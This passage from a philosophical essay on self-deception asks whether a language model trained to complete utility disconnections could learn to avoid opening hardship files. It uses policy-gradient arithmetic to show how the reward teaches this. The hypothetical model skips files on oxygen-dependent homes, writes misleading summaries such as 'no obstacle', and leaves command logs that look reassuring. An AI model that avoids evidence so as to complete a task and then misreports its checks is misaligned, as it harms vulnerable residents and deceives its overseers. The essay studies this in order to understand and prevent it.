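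*Real self-deception* (Mele 1997) describes the order of preferences that Talbott has in mind. Both the self-deceiver and someone who isn't tempted to deceive himself would most like to believe that he is healthy and be right. The self-deceiver's second choice is to believe that he is healthy and be wrong, which the other person ranks last. The self-deceiver's ranking seems to describe Parker well, but we could accept it without thinking that he has a plan, since he might have these preferences and never decide to act on them.

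Bermúdez argues that we need intention to explain why self-deception is so selective. A man may deceive himself about his artistic talent yet see clearly that his wife is unfaithful, although he badly wants both to be talented and to have a faithful wife. If wanting something were enough to bias him, we'd expect him to be wrong about both. Bermúdez's answer is that the man intends to acquire one belief and not the other. Mele replies that whatever explains why he formed the intention in only one case might explain the biased thinking directly, without the intention.

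Mele's reply also applies to the utility's model. If the model readily opens billing files but leaves hardship files shut, something must explain this selectivity. The model could be aiming to stay ignorant, but opening billing files could also have led to more reward.

### Turning away from what one knows

According to Lynch's 2014 paper, the most popular suggestion among intentionalists is that people deceive themselves by steering their attention. Davidson wrote that the act might be "no more than an intentional directing of attention away from the evidence".

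Lynch illustrates this with Gloria, who has married a charming man named Tony. He keeps odd hours and doesn't say much about his job at his uncle's company. One day she sees a headline linking the uncle to organized crime, and the strange details about Tony fit together. She shuts the paper, pushes the article out of her mind, and reminds herself of Tony's good qualities. Lynch calls this a flight response and contrasts it with a fight response, in which she would think about the article and try to explain it away.

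Flight seems to avoid the dynamic paradox. Gloria would find it hard to believe an excuse she had made up to fool herself. But thinking of something else in order to forget is no odder than lying down in order to fall asleep.

Lynch objects that turning away from evidence doesn't get rid of it. Sooner or later Gloria will wonder again whether Tony is a criminal. If she then remembers the article, she will draw the same conclusion. So the plan works only if she forgets the article just when it is most relevant.

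Lynch doubts that ignoring evidence would make Gloria give it less weight while she still remembers it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal. Once you have measured them, you won't come to believe again that they are unequal by staring at them, unless you forget the measurement. To change her mind about what the article shows, Gloria would have to reinterpret it, which means thinking about it.

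The question is then whether people can make themselves forget things by suppressing them. Anderson and Green found in 2001 that suppressing neutral word associations made them modestly harder to recall, but Bulevich and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2006. Rassin, Merckelbach and Muris showed people a film clip of a bear attacking a man and told half of them not to think about it. Five hours later, this half remembered the clip as well as the others did. Trinder and Salkovskis asked people to record an unpleasant thought whenever it came to mind over four days. Those who tried to suppress the thought recorded it more than twice as often as those who merely took note of it.

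These results count against the idea that people can ordinarily come to hold a false belief through suppression. But the studies Lynch describes lasted a week at most, while suppression in a marriage could go on for years. His survey also ends in 2014, so later research could change this conclusion.

His objection doesn't apply to refusing to look, because it concerns only evidence already encountered. If Gloria had stopped reading newspapers when she first wondered about Tony's job, she would have had no article to forget. Similarly, a language model that never opens the hardship file has no text to remove from its input. Once it opens the file, the text normally stays in its input for the rest of the task, and the model can't remove it by writing about something else.

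Gloria may not have wanted to deceive herself. Perhaps she shut the paper because it made her feel sick. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, defends a view that would fit her case, that people become self-deceived through their own intentional actions but without intending to deceive themselves. So even if a self-deceiver acts intentionally, as Parker does when he avoids discussing his tremors with colleagues, that doesn't settle what he intended to achieve.

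### The planted diary

Someone with a bad memory can come to believe her own lie without suppressing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who has been doing something illegal. She destroys the records and writes false diary entries and emails to cover it up, knowing that she will probably forget doing this. When investigators accuse her a year later, she reads her diary and sincerely concludes that she wasn't involved.

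Bermúdez and Roy Sorensen use cases of this kind to defend intentional self-deception. Both paradoxes disappear when the deception takes place over time. The official first believes she is guilty and later believes she is innocent, but never both at once. She can also carry out her plan knowingly, because she will have forgotten it by the time it has to work.

Some philosophers don't think this is self-deception. Robert Audi, in a commentary published with Mele's article, discusses a similar prank with a diary and calls it only "self-caused deception". The victim ends up with an ordinary false belief based on apparently good evidence, without the tension Audi expects in a self-deceiver, who at some level knows the truth. Audi thinks being self-deceived depends on a person's current state, not on how he got there, so a perfect replica of a self-deceived man would be self-deceived from the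 moment it existed. Even if Audi is right, the official still caused her own false belief on purpose.

One might try to describe a trained model in the same way, with the model in training as the earlier self and the deployed model as the later one. Training makes the deployed model likely to miss something, just as what the official did makes her later self likely to miss her guilt. The deployed model needn't have any record of the updates that changed it, just as the official doesn't remember the forgery. If the parallel held, the model's ignorance could be intentional even though nothing in the deployed model intends it.

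It is hard to find anything in training that corresponds to the official. The obvious candidate is the optimizer, the procedure that changes the weights. The official has to have a particular fact in mind, that she took part in the crime, or she wouldn't know which records to destroy or what to write in the diary. The optimizer works with rewards and gradients. If the model opened a file during training, the word "ventilator" may be in the text from which the optimizer computes a gradient, but nothing in the update rule represents the proposition that someone depends on a ventilator, or the model's not finding this out. If opening hardship files had led to higher rewards, the same procedure would have made the model more likely to open them.

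A better candidate is the model itself at an earlier stage of training. It may have opened some hardship files and represented what they said. But the official acted *in order to* make her later self ignorant, and the earlier model may not have. A burglar who forgets his crime after a blow to the head hasn't deceived himself. The official also hid a fact she once knew, while the deployed model misses a fact about a household it may never have come across in training.

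The parallel with planting a diary would be much closer in the unusual case where a model in training understood how the updates would change it, and left files unopened so that later versions of itself would do the same. To show that this had happened, researchers would need evidence of what the model represented and aimed at during training, not just evidence that training changed its behavior.

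The diary also has a closer counterpart within a single task. Suppose the utility's software periodically has the model replace its long working record with a short summary and continue from the summary alone. The model opens a hardship file and represents the danger to the resident. In its summary it writes "hardship file checked, no obstacle", and later it disconnects the home because of that line. If it left out the ventilator so that it wouldn't have to stop, it did what the official did, but it might just have written a bad summary.

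### What an intentionalist would have to find

The summary would count as a planted diary only if the model had an aim in writing it. Likewise, the model would need an aim in leaving the file unopened. An intentionalist would have to find that the model represents staying ignorant as a goal and that this goal guides what it does.

To intend to stay ignorant, a model needs more than a representation of the wider task. It may well have a pattern that stands for completing the disconnection, but that is not an aim of staying ignorant, and neither is Smith's doctor's plan to spend the evening on something other than his medical journal. An inclination away from the file isn't enough either. Mele describes intending to do something as being settled on doing it, or on trying to, which goes beyond wanting to do it. We might expect an aim to show up in a model as flexibility. If the utility started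 displaying the hardship information on the main account page, a model that had only learned not to open a certain kind of file would presumably read it there, whereas a model that aimed to stay ignorant would have a reason to avoid that page too.

It is less clear whether the model would have to know about its aim. Lynch argues that doing something intentionally requires knowing that one is doing it. A man who unknowingly bids for a forgery at an auction intends to bid for the painting, but not to bid for a forgery. Bermúdez objects that people lose awareness of their intentions during long projects, as when a wage earner works all day without thinking about his wages. Lynch replies that the wage earner still knows why he is working, since he could tell you at once if you asked.

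Some psychologists have reported that people flexibly pursue goals without being conscious of them, but both this research and its relevance to self-deception are controversial. If the research holds up, a model might have an aim that it couldn't report. If Lynch is right, a model with an intention should be able to tell us about it. But a model might also give a fluent explanation unrelated to why it acted, so its answer wouldn't establish whether it had the intention.

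None of this requires training to have had a purpose, because a model could form the aim in the middle of a task. It might write in its working notes that the hardship file could force it to stop, so it will go ahead without opening it. If this reasoning determined its next command, the model would be leaving the file shut on purpose, even if nobody at the utility had wanted that and the optimizer had represented no such aim. Similarly, Burke's upbringing may explain why he is so frightened of doctors, but he still decides not to go. The model could also read its own notes without spoiling the plan, because they would contain its reason for leaving the file shut but not the file's contents.

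## Can a desire bias inquiry without any intention?

Parker, the neurologist who blames his tremor on stress, may never have set out to fool himself. He badly wants not to have Parkinson's disease, and that might be enough to distort how he reads his symptoms. On a motivational-bias account of self-deception, a desire or emotion biases how a person handles evidence, and the person need not intend it. The account doesn't require people to lie to themselves, so it avoids the paradoxes of doing so. If such an account is right, a model could be motivated not to see something without aiming to stay ignorant.

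### Mele's conditions

Mele has worked out this kind of account in the most detail. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, holds that a person deceives herself in coming to believe *p* if:

1. *p* is false.
2. Her motivation biases how she treats data that bear on *p*, or seem to.
3. This biased treatment causes her belief in a nondeviant way.
4. The data she has at the time support *not-p* better than *p*.

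Mele claims that these conditions are jointly enough for self-deception, not that every case must meet all of them. He requires the belief to be false only because of what "deceived" means. Someone who reaches a true belief by wishful reasoning isn't deceived in holding it. "Nondeviant" excludes freak causal chains, as it did for Wieland, and Mele admits it is hard to say exactly which chains those are.

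The fourth condition, about evidence, matters most for the unopened hardship file. Mele imagines Betty, who works for a political candidate she admires. She has heard his opponents call him sexist and hopes that he isn't. She searches his voting record for signs that he is fair to women and asks colleagues in the campaign office what he is like, but she misses obvious evidence that he is sexist. The evidence she ends up with may favor him. Mele still calls her self-deceived, so he doesn't think the fourth condition is necessary. Davidson and some others require it, as does the definition of self-deception we have been using. Whether or not Betty counts as self-deceived, a desire can evidently affect what she finds out by affecting where she looks.

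The utility's model could be in a similar position, since it may have read nothing that suggests a ventilator. But Betty ends up with a false belief about her candidate, while the model may have no belief about whether anyone in the house is ill. In that case it doesn't meet Mele's conditions, though its search could still be biased.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Holton, who thinks a person could meet the four conditions while knowing exactly what she was doing. She would readily admit that she ignores certain data because they threaten a belief she cherishes. Holton would call her willfully ignorant rather than self-deceived. Mele has since added two conditions to answer such criticisms. The person must consciously believe there is a significant chance that *p* is false, and she must reach her belief by reflective reasoning that she wrongly thinks is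 properly directed.

### Four routes to a biased belief

Mele describes four ways in which wanting *p* to be true can lead someone to believe it. Two of them involve misreading evidence. In one, the person dismisses evidence against *p*. When a journal rejects Rex's paper, he decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points, but a few days later, in a calmer mood, he sees that they were right. In the other, the person treats evidence against *p* as evidence for it. Sid is in love with Roz, who turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, and he concludes that she is playing hard to get.

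A person can also attend selectively to evidence she already has. Beth is twelve, her father has recently died, and she wants to have been his favorite. She lingers over photographs of him doting on her because they comfort her, and neglects photographs of him with her brothers because they hurt. She comes to believe that he loved her most, though the family albums show that he much preferred the boys' company. Mele grants that people sometimes direct their attention on purpose. Ann, for example, may tell herself that it is a waste of time to consider whether her husband is having an affair, and so avoid the question. But her attention may also drift away whenever the subject comes up, just because it is unpleasant.

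Betty's selective gathering of evidence is harder to explain, because reading a voting record isn't pleasant in the way that looking at a happy photograph is. Mele argues that desires can trigger biases that people have anyway. People notice and remember vivid facts better than dull ones, and they judge things to be common if examples come easily to mind. When they test an idea, they search more for instances that fit it than for ones that don't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. This happens even when they have no stake in the answer. Betty's hope may only affect which idea she tests. If she asks whether her candidate is fair to women, rather than whether he is sexist, an ordinary search for confirming instances will lead her to the votes that make him look good.

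The same search could happen without a desire causing it. The utility's instructions might tell the model to check whether an account is "clear for disconnection", and the model might then read only the entries that could confirm this. Mele calls such biases "cold", meaning unmotivated. The bias would be motivated only if the model tested whether the account was clear, rather than whether it wasn't, because of something the model wanted.

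### Coffee drinkers and test strips

Experimental evidence suggests that what people want affects what they conclude. Mele describes a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a breast disease associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Greater knowledge of caffeine among heavy consumers doesn't seem to explain this, because among the men, the heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than the light ones. The difference between the two groups of women also disappeared when Kunda made the danger sound modest. So the women seem to have been responding to the threat.

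The threatened women may have read less carefully. Liberman and Chaiken tested this explanation in a 1992 study that Lynch describes. They gave women four research reports, three that linked caffeine to the disease and one that didn't. A memory test showed that the coffee drinkers had attended equally to both kinds of report. But compared with women who drank no coffee, they found more flaws in the threatening reports and fewer in the reassuring one.

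This counts against selective attention as the explanation in that study. It doesn't show much about selective gathering, because the researchers gave everyone the same reports and so couldn't detect whether a woman would avoid articles about caffeine. An experiment Frey published in 1981 is more relevant to selective gathering. He led people to believe they had done badly on an intelligence test, and they then preferred reading articles that criticized intelligence tests to articles that supported them.

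People also differ in when they stop looking. Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, describes an experiment in which Ditto and Lopez told people that a strip of paper would test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed color. People who thought this meant they were healthy accepted the result sooner. People who thought it meant they had the deficiency left the strip in the cup for longer, dipped it in again, shook it and blew on it. The people with good news weren't avoiding anything, but they would have been less likely to notice a faulty test.

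### What a mistake costs

The behavior with the strips fits a theory that Mele borrows from psychology and calls the FTL theory, after Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. On this theory, people who test a hypothesis are mainly trying to avoid harmful mistakes. They stop testing and settle on a belief once their confidence reaches a threshold. The worse it would be for them to accept the hypothesis wrongly, the higher the threshold and the more evidence they need. Thresholds also depend on what Trope and Liberman call the "cost of information", meaning the effort and resources that a search takes. We have called this friction, as distinct from the inconvenience of what one might find.

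People differ over which mistake is worse. Many people would think it worse to suspect a faithful spouse than to trust an unfaithful one. An insecure, jealous husband may feel the opposite, and so become convinced on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair, even though he wants her to be faithful. Mele calls this *twisted* self-deception, because the husband believes something he wants to be false. Mele also argues that no one has to calculate how bad each mistake would be. A strong aversion to one mistake can make a person seek and notice evidence on one side, even if she doesn't believe this will help her avoid the mistake.

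Some simple arithmetic shows how costs produce a threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs 9 and a missed danger costs 1, and let $c$ be someone's confidence that the danger is real. Raising the alarm is a mistake if there is no danger, so its expected cost is $9(1-c)$. Staying silent is a mistake if there is one, so its expected cost is $c$. Raising the alarm is cheaper only when

$$9(1-c) < c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad c > 0.9$$

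At 80% confidence, the alarm has an expected loss of 1.8 and silence has an expected loss of 0.8. If the utility trained its model on these losses, and a false alarm meant sparing a household with no medical need, the model could be 80% confident that someone in a house depends on a ventilator and still disconnect the house.

If the evidence supports 80%, this model's estimate is not biased. Its threshold is also rational given the penalties assigned to each error. Those penalties are appalling, because they make a needless delay nine times as bad as switching off someone's ventilator, but the fault lies with whoever chose them.

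The model would be biased if the costs also distorted its estimate. Suppose it looks only for reassuring entries, treats them as a fair sample, and ends up 60% confident of a danger when the full record would justify 95%. It disconnects the home, although 95% should have triggered the alarm even at these costs. In effect, it has allowed for the cost of false alarms twice, once when gathering evidence and again when deciding what to do. Its threshold is still rational, but its bias leads to worse decisions even by the utility's standards.

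The evidence needed to act on a claim isn't necessarily the evidence needed to believe it. Lynch imagines Frank, an engineer who must decide whether an aeroplane is fit to fly. Wrongly approving it could kill people, while wrongly grounding it would only waste resources, so he demands strong evidence before approving it. If the plane was ready all along, Frank has been too cautious, but he has hardly deceived himself, and he may not even believe the plane is unfit. Similarly, a driver on a remote and dangerous road may assume that a car is coming around every blind bend without thinking it likely. The model that disconnects at 80% acts as if nobody were in danger, but it needn't believe that.

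Penalties for mistakes alone also don't explain why a model would refuse to look. Suppose opening the hardship file would settle whether anyone is in danger. If the model is 20% confident that someone is, going ahead without looking has an expected penalty of 0.2, so opening the file is worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is smaller. If only mistakes are penalized, the model has no reason to prefer ignorance. It would have a reason if finding out were penalized even when what it found was true. This would be the case if the model lost its reward whenever it stopped, whether or not anyone was in danger.

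Lynch makes a similar objection to the way Mele applies the theory to self-deception. A man who concludes that he is seriously ill will be distressed whether he is right or wrong, so wanting to avoid that distress isn't the same as wanting to avoid an error. Burke's dread of the doctor is similar, since a more accurate test wouldn't make him any keener to go.

### Beliefs that comfort

Other philosophers give distress a bigger role. Mark Johnston compares self-deception to a tropism, such as a plant's turning toward the sun. When a person anxiously wants something to be true, the desire tends to produce the comforting belief without serving as a *reason* for it. She doesn't think "I want this to be true, so I'll believe it". The tendency persists because it brings relief, but she doesn't choose the belief in order to feel better.

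The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Allison, who believes, against the evidence, that her daughter has no learning difficulties. On accounts like Johnston's, the belief's function is to quell her fear, and this function explains why she misreads the evidence.

Annette Barnes requires that the self-deceptive belief reduce the person's anxiety, but the belief itself can be unpleasant. For example, someone who is anxious about her house burning down may come to believe that she left a burner on. The belief prompts her to check the stove, so she ends up less anxious.

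Lynch thinks it is implausible that self-deceivers care mainly about their own anxiety. A person who sees signs of a serious illness fears the illness and what it would do to his future far more than the unpleasantness of believing he has it. Lynch may be right about what people care about, but a belief could still persist because it relieves anxiety, even if the person never thinks about that anxiety.

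A system without feelings couldn't fit Barnes's account, because it would have no anxiety to reduce. It also couldn't fully have the tropism Johnston describes, which begins with an anxious desire. But it could have something with the same causal structure, in which one state regularly produces another that the evidence doesn't support, with no reasoning in between.

Mele's four conditions don't mention feelings, so a system without feelings could meet them if it could have beliefs and desires at all. A system can have a threshold even without desires. A smoke detector has one, and its manufacturer may have set it by weighing false alarms against missed fires. But the FTL theory defines the cost of a mistake as what a person could reasonably expect it to be, given her desires and beliefs. A smoke detector has no desires, so its mistakes have no cost to it in this sense.

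### Why some desires and not others?

Most desires don't bias our beliefs, so Bermúdez thought that only an intention could explain the would-be artist's selective self-deception. He raised this objection in *Self-deception and selectivity* against Mele's claims that motivation biases how a person treats the data and that this biased treatment causes the belief.

Mele replies that we can explain which desires bias belief by comparing how bad different mistakes would be for the believer. For example, Josh loves a particular chocolate and hopes that its producers don't exploit farmers. No other chocolate gives him as much pleasure, so he would lose a lot by wrongly believing that they do, and little by wrongly believing that they don't. He therefore needs much more evidence to believe that they exploit farmers than to believe that they don't. But suppose he works for an organization that promotes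 fair trade. He would lose credibility if the producers of the chocolate he eats turned out to exploit farmers, so he is more sensitive to evidence that they do, although he hopes just as much as before that they don't.

This is a good reply if we can find out what a person has to lose without first looking at what he believes. If our only evidence that the would-be artist has more to lose by doubting his talent is that he deceives himself about it, we haven't explained anything. Researchers have an advantage with models, because they can change one penalty in training and keep the others fixed. They would still have to show that the penalty is bad *for the model*.

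Bermúdez replies that a person could have the desire and face those consequences without deceiving herself. Some of his opponents answer that belief is too complicated to expect a complete explanation of every case. Others think emotion partly explains why some people deceive themselves and others don't. They think it also matters how threatening a person finds the evidence, how ambiguous it is, and how well she could cope with the truth.

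Jurjako argues that intentionalists have the same problem with intentions, and concludes that the objection sets too high a standard for psychological explanation. Bermudez responds with an account of how people form intentions, but even if it succeeds, it doesn't refute Mele's earlier point that whatever leads to the intention might produce the bias directly. The objection shows that a desire is never the whole explanation, but not that the missing part is an intention.

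### Looking for good news

Lynch thinks people deceive themselves through intentional actions, but without intending to deceive themselves. Lynch's first example is PJ Howard, a wealthy businessman. In 2008 an Irish court sentenced his partner, Sharon Collins, to six years in prison for conspiring to murder him and his two sons. She had hired a hitman through a website. A lead investigator said he had never seen so much evidence against one person. But Howard kissed her as he left the witness box, visited her in jail, and spent a large sum on private investigators to support her appeal. Lynch takes this as a sign that Howard really believed she was innocent.

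On Lynch's account, a man like Howard is distressed by the evidence and looks for flaws in it. He does this intentionally, but he isn't trying to make himself believe anything. Looking for flaws is not wrong in itself. He is biased because he doesn't check the reassuring evidence just as strictly or look just as hard for evidence against her. Lynch thinks he neglects to do these things rather than refuses to, so he needn't be aware of the omissions.

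This account fits the coffee drinkers well and unifies most of Mele's routes. Rex found fault with his referees, and Betty found flattering votes, because that is what each was looking for.

Lynch distinguishes two ways a desire can explain something. A man's desire for food explains his efforts to get some by showing what he was after. It may also make him salivate, but salivating isn't something he does for a reason. Lynch suspects that philosophers would say the desire *motivates* the efforts and merely *causes* the salivation. In these terms, Johnston's tropism would be caused rather than motivated.

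That usage seems too narrow for our question. When Burke keeps putting off seeing the doctor without ever deciding not to go, it would be odd to deny that his dread motivates the delay just because he hasn't adopted it as a reason.

A model's working notes could show the pattern Lynch describes. The model might question every sign that a resident is ill but accept every sign that the disconnection can go ahead. His theory fits the unopened file less well, because the search he describes begins when a person meets unwelcome evidence, and the model may not have met any.

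### Leaving a comfortable belief alone

In Gibson's theory, self-deception has two stages and can start without a threat. In the first stage, a belief forms without any intention, often through a mental shortcut. For instance, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball seems at first to cost 10 cents. Working out that the ball costs 5 cents takes some effort, and people can choose whether to make that effort.

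In the second stage, the person does not question the belief. On Gibson's definition, she is self-deceived if she intentionally fails to seek, recognize or appreciate available evidence against *p*, for reasons that come from her desire that *p* be true, and this failure allows her to keep believing *p*. Gibson presents this as a common route to self-deception, but not the only one.

Suppose a woman has a disease, but her first test gives a false negative, as that test often does. She concludes that she is healthy. So far, she is mistaken only because the test is unreliable. If she then doesn't ask how reliable the test is, because she wants to keep believing that she is healthy, she is self-deceived.

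Gibson thinks this avoids a problem that Robert Lockie raised for Mele. Beth finds the photographs of her brothers painful in themselves, but most unwelcome evidence is unpleasant only because of what it is evidence *for*. To avoid it for that reason, a person seemingly must already understand what it shows, which makes it hard to see how she could still fool herself. In Gibson's theory, she only has to be comfortable with what she already believes, so she doesn't need to find any particular evidence threatening.

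This helps with the puzzle about how information that has never reached you could keep you from hearing it over the phone, because the comfort of your present belief can affect you before the phone rings. But it is still unclear why comfort would make someone leave a belief unchecked unless she sensed that checking might disturb it. Without that sense, the omission hardly seems intentional. Gibson argues that people can start checking their beliefs without first doubting them, but this shows that the person *could* have checked, not that she intentionally didn't. Lynch's description of such omissions as neglect seems more accurate here.

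Gibson's examples are also broader than the definition. A detective who fixes on a suspect too early may just have confirmation bias. Gibson counts her as self-deceived if a desire to see the suspect convicted, or just to close the investigation, keeps her from seeing the evidence against her theory. Gibson also mentions the desire to avoid effort. But wanting to close the case isn't the same as wanting the suspect to be guilty, and someone who hates effort would leave welcome and unwelcome beliefs equally unchecked. The definition is better than the examples because it keeps self-deception distinct from laziness.

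The utility's model might fit much of this description. It could start by assuming that a household is clear to disconnect, and never check. It would fit the full description only if it didn't check because it wanted the household to be clear.

### Whose desire?

Every account in this family requires something like that desire. Van Leeuwen (2013), in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, lists as a point of consensus that a desire, an emotion or a similar state motivates self-deception. Mele (2003), in *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, leaves open the possibility that an emotion sometimes biases a belief without motivation playing a part, but the emotion would still belong to the person who holds the belief.

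An account of biased inquiry can leave out intention and still include a motive. An intention would explain how a person organizes what she does around an aim, while the desire explains why her errors favor one side. When Kunda reduced the threat, heavy caffeine consumers were as convinced as everyone else. If Betty had no hopes for her candidate and still searched his record in the same lopsided way, she would just be careless, and Mele would have no grounds for calling her self-deceived.

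The desire also has to be the believer's own. Suppose Beth doesn't care whether she was her father's favorite, but her aunt wants her to have been. The aunt makes the family album and chooses pictures of Beth with her father because she finds them more touching. Beth looks through the album and falsely concludes that he loved her most. A desire shaped her evidence without anyone intending to mislead her, but Beth hasn't deceived herself, because the desire was her aunt's. The utility's model may be in the same position. The utility wanted the bills paid or the homes disconnected, and its wishes shaped the training, but it doesn't follow that the model wanted anything.

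## How can training produce a model that does not look?

The utility may want its bills paid, but the training procedure only scores completed disconnections. That can be enough to make a model stop opening hardship files. In the simplest version of the case, the model's only choice is whether to open the file. It then disconnects the household unless it finds something in the file that requires it to stop.

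### The update for a single choice

Let $P$ be the chance that the model opens the file. One adjustable number, $\theta$, sets this chance through a logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

When $\theta$ is 0, the model opens the file half the time. Raising $\theta$ moves $P$ toward 1 and lowering it moves $P$ toward 0, though $P$ never reaches either.

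If the model skips the file, it always completes the disconnection and earns 1, even if someone inside depends on a ventilator. Let $q$ be the chance that the file contains something that forces a stop, in which case a model that looks earns nothing for the disconnection. The utility might also add a bonus $b$ for checking and subtract a penalty $c$ for the extra command. On average, looking then earns $1 - q + b - c$, where $q$ reflects the inconvenience of what the file might contain and $c$ reflects the friction of opening it.

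The basic update multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of what the model did. For this curve, the gradient is $1-P$ if the model looked and $-P$ if it skipped. Since it looks with probability $P$ and skips with probability $1-P$, the expected gradient is

$$P(1-P)(1-q+b-c) - (1-P)P \cdot 1 = P(1-P)(b-q-c)$$

So the model learns to look more often if the bonus is larger than the inconvenience and friction together, and less often if it is smaller. The factor $P(1-P)$ affects only how fast this change happens. It is largest at $P = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks toward zero as the model settles on either choice.

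*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) proves a version of this for any number of actions. The expected change in the number behind an action is the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its expected reward and the model's average reward. With two actions, that difference for looking is $(1-P)(b-q-c)$, which gives the same formula.

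### Inconvenience and friction

Suppose one file in five forces a stop, and the utility neither rewards nor penalizes checking. Then $q = 0.2$ and $b = c = 0$, and at $P = 0.5$ the expected gradient is $0.25 \times (-0.2) = -0.05$.

Over 100 attempts, the model skips the file 50 times and earns 1 each time. Each skip contributes $-0.5$, for a total of $-25$. The model opens the file the other 50 times. In 40 of these cases it finds nothing and earns 1, and each case contributes $+0.5$, for a total of $+20$. In the other 10 it has to stop and earns nothing, so these cases contribute nothing. The sum is $-5$, or $-0.05$ per attempt. The model is never penalized for finding a ventilator, but the sum is negative because it earns nothing the 10 times it has to stop, when skipping would have earned 1 each time.

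Now suppose no file forces a stop, but opening one reduces the reward by 0.2, so $c = 0.2$ and $q = b = 0$. Each of the 50 looks receives a reward of 0.8 and contributes $+0.4$. The total is again $+20$, and the expected gradient is again $-0.05$.

The two gradients are also equal at every other value of $P$, so the expected course of training is the same for both models. If the step size is 1 and every update has its expected size, $P$ falls from 50% to 10% in about 66 updates and to 1% in about 540. Both models end up with the same $\theta$, so nobody could tell from $\theta$ alone whether inconvenience or friction had produced it. If the utility dropped its rule about medical equipment, neither model would start looking unless training continued. If one habit could be motivated and the other not, the difference would have to depend on something other than $\theta$.

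Developers often discourage tool use on purpose, because each call to an outside tool such as a search engine takes time and money. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) describes training in which each tool call reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05. In a model with 7 billion weights, the average number of tool-call turns fell from 6.83 to 2.77, with no loss of accuracy. But a flat penalty is the same whether or not a call was worth making. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, warn that it may also suppress tool use on hard questions, where the model needs the help. Their method penalizes tool calls more heavily on questions the model usually gets right. At the utility, a flat penalty would discourage opening a hardship file equally, whether the account suggests that an invalid lives there or that nobody does.

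### Looking only where it is safe

So far the model has had one habit for all households. Suppose it can now see a cue, such as the note on the account that mentions a weekly delivery of oxygen or of groceries, and can learn a separate $P$ for each. The utility pays a bonus of 0.1 for checking and charges nothing. Among the grocery homes, 5% of files force a stop, and among the oxygen homes 60% do. At $P = 0.5$ the expected gradients are

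$$0.25\,(0.1 - 0.05) = +0.0125 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.25\,(0.1 - 0.6) = -0.125$$

The model therefore learns to open the files of grocery homes and skip those of oxygen homes. This selective avoidance is the opposite of what the hardship rule is meant to achieve. A log of the model's commands might still look reassuring, because it would show many opened files.

The bonus matters because the model learns to look wherever $q$ is below $b - c$. Here $b - c$ is 0.1, which lies between the values of $q$ for the two kinds of home. Without a bonus, training would discourage looking in both, but twelve times as strongly at first in the oxygen homes. If the utility stopped training partway, the model would still look less in the oxygen homes than in the others.

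Training can select for skipping the oxygen homes in particular only if something in the network already differs, or can come to differ, between an oxygen home and a grocery home. If the model has a single $P$ for all households, only the average risk matters. When oxygen homes make up fewer than one household in eleven, the average $q$ is below 0.1 and the model learns to open every file, including the ones most likely to stop it. When they make up more, it learns to open none.

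The simplest network that could produce that difference would do so with a single weight that lowers $\theta$ whenever the word "oxygen" appears. It is hard to call that a suspicion, because the weight would have nothing to do with illness. If homes with a green door had the risky files, the same procedure would attach the same weight to the word "green".

Training does attach tool use to cues as arbitrary as this. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. They added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number to every factual question. After training, adding the same tag to school mathematics problems raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. Training with programming-related tags on the mathematics problems had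 no comparable effect. The model had hardly improved at that mathematics, and Yang and colleagues think a cue affects tool use only once the model has learned to use the tool well. The cue's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Those models learned to look in response to a cue, while the disconnection model would learn not to look, but the same lesson applies. If a model skips the file when the note mentions oxygen, it is responding to something in the note, though perhaps only to a word that was associated with lower rewards. Testing it on notes that never appeared in training could reveal more. The account might mention a dialysis appointment, or a customer might ask how long the power will be off because of "my husband's machine". If the model skips those files too, whatever controls its looking tracks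 medical need across different kinds of evidence. That would be much closer to the suspicion Lynch requires, which has to concern the fact in question. Even then, it might track something broader, such as any sign that the model will have to stop the disconnection. A note about a pending court order, which would also block the disconnection but has nothing to do with illness, could distinguish these possibilities.

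Selective looking can also result from differences in file length. If sick residents have longer files and the utility charges by the page, $c$ is higher for just those homes, and friction alone would teach the model to avoid opening those files. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the files equally long.

### Paying for the check

The utility could prevent all this by changing the reward. It could pay the model as much for a justified stop as for a disconnection, so that $q$ drops out of the formula. It could also find out afterwards which disconnections were wrong and charge $L$ for each of them. Skipping would then earn $1 - qL$ on average, and the difference between looking and skipping would become

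$$q(L-1) + b - c$$

If $L$ is greater than 1, the advantage of looking grows with the risk. With a charge of 3 and the same bonus of 0.1, that advantage is 0.2 for the grocery homes and 1.3 for the oxygen homes, so training pushes hardest toward looking where someone is most likely to be in danger. The model learned to avoid looking because the reward included no charge for a wrongful disconnection.

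If a utility doesn't find out about its mistakes, though, it has to reward the check itself. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng et al., 2026) tests a similar approach on models that search simulated scenes. In one task, a model lifts cups to find a red cylinder and can answer at any time. If only right answers are rewarded, a lucky guess scores as much as an answer based on evidence, so the model can't learn when to stop searching. The paper's reward instead depends on which answers are still possible given the evidence so far. If the cylinder could be under either of two cups, lifting another cup scores about 0 and guessing scores about −7, whether or not the guess is right. On three benchmarks, models trained this way had enough evidence when they answered in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% before.

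Unlike the utility's flat bonus, this reward favors looking only while the evidence leaves the answer open. But assigning it requires determining which answers the evidence still allows. The simulator can do that for cups, while a real utility would need another way to judge whether an account leaves open the possibility of a medical need.

### Training can only discourage what the model tries

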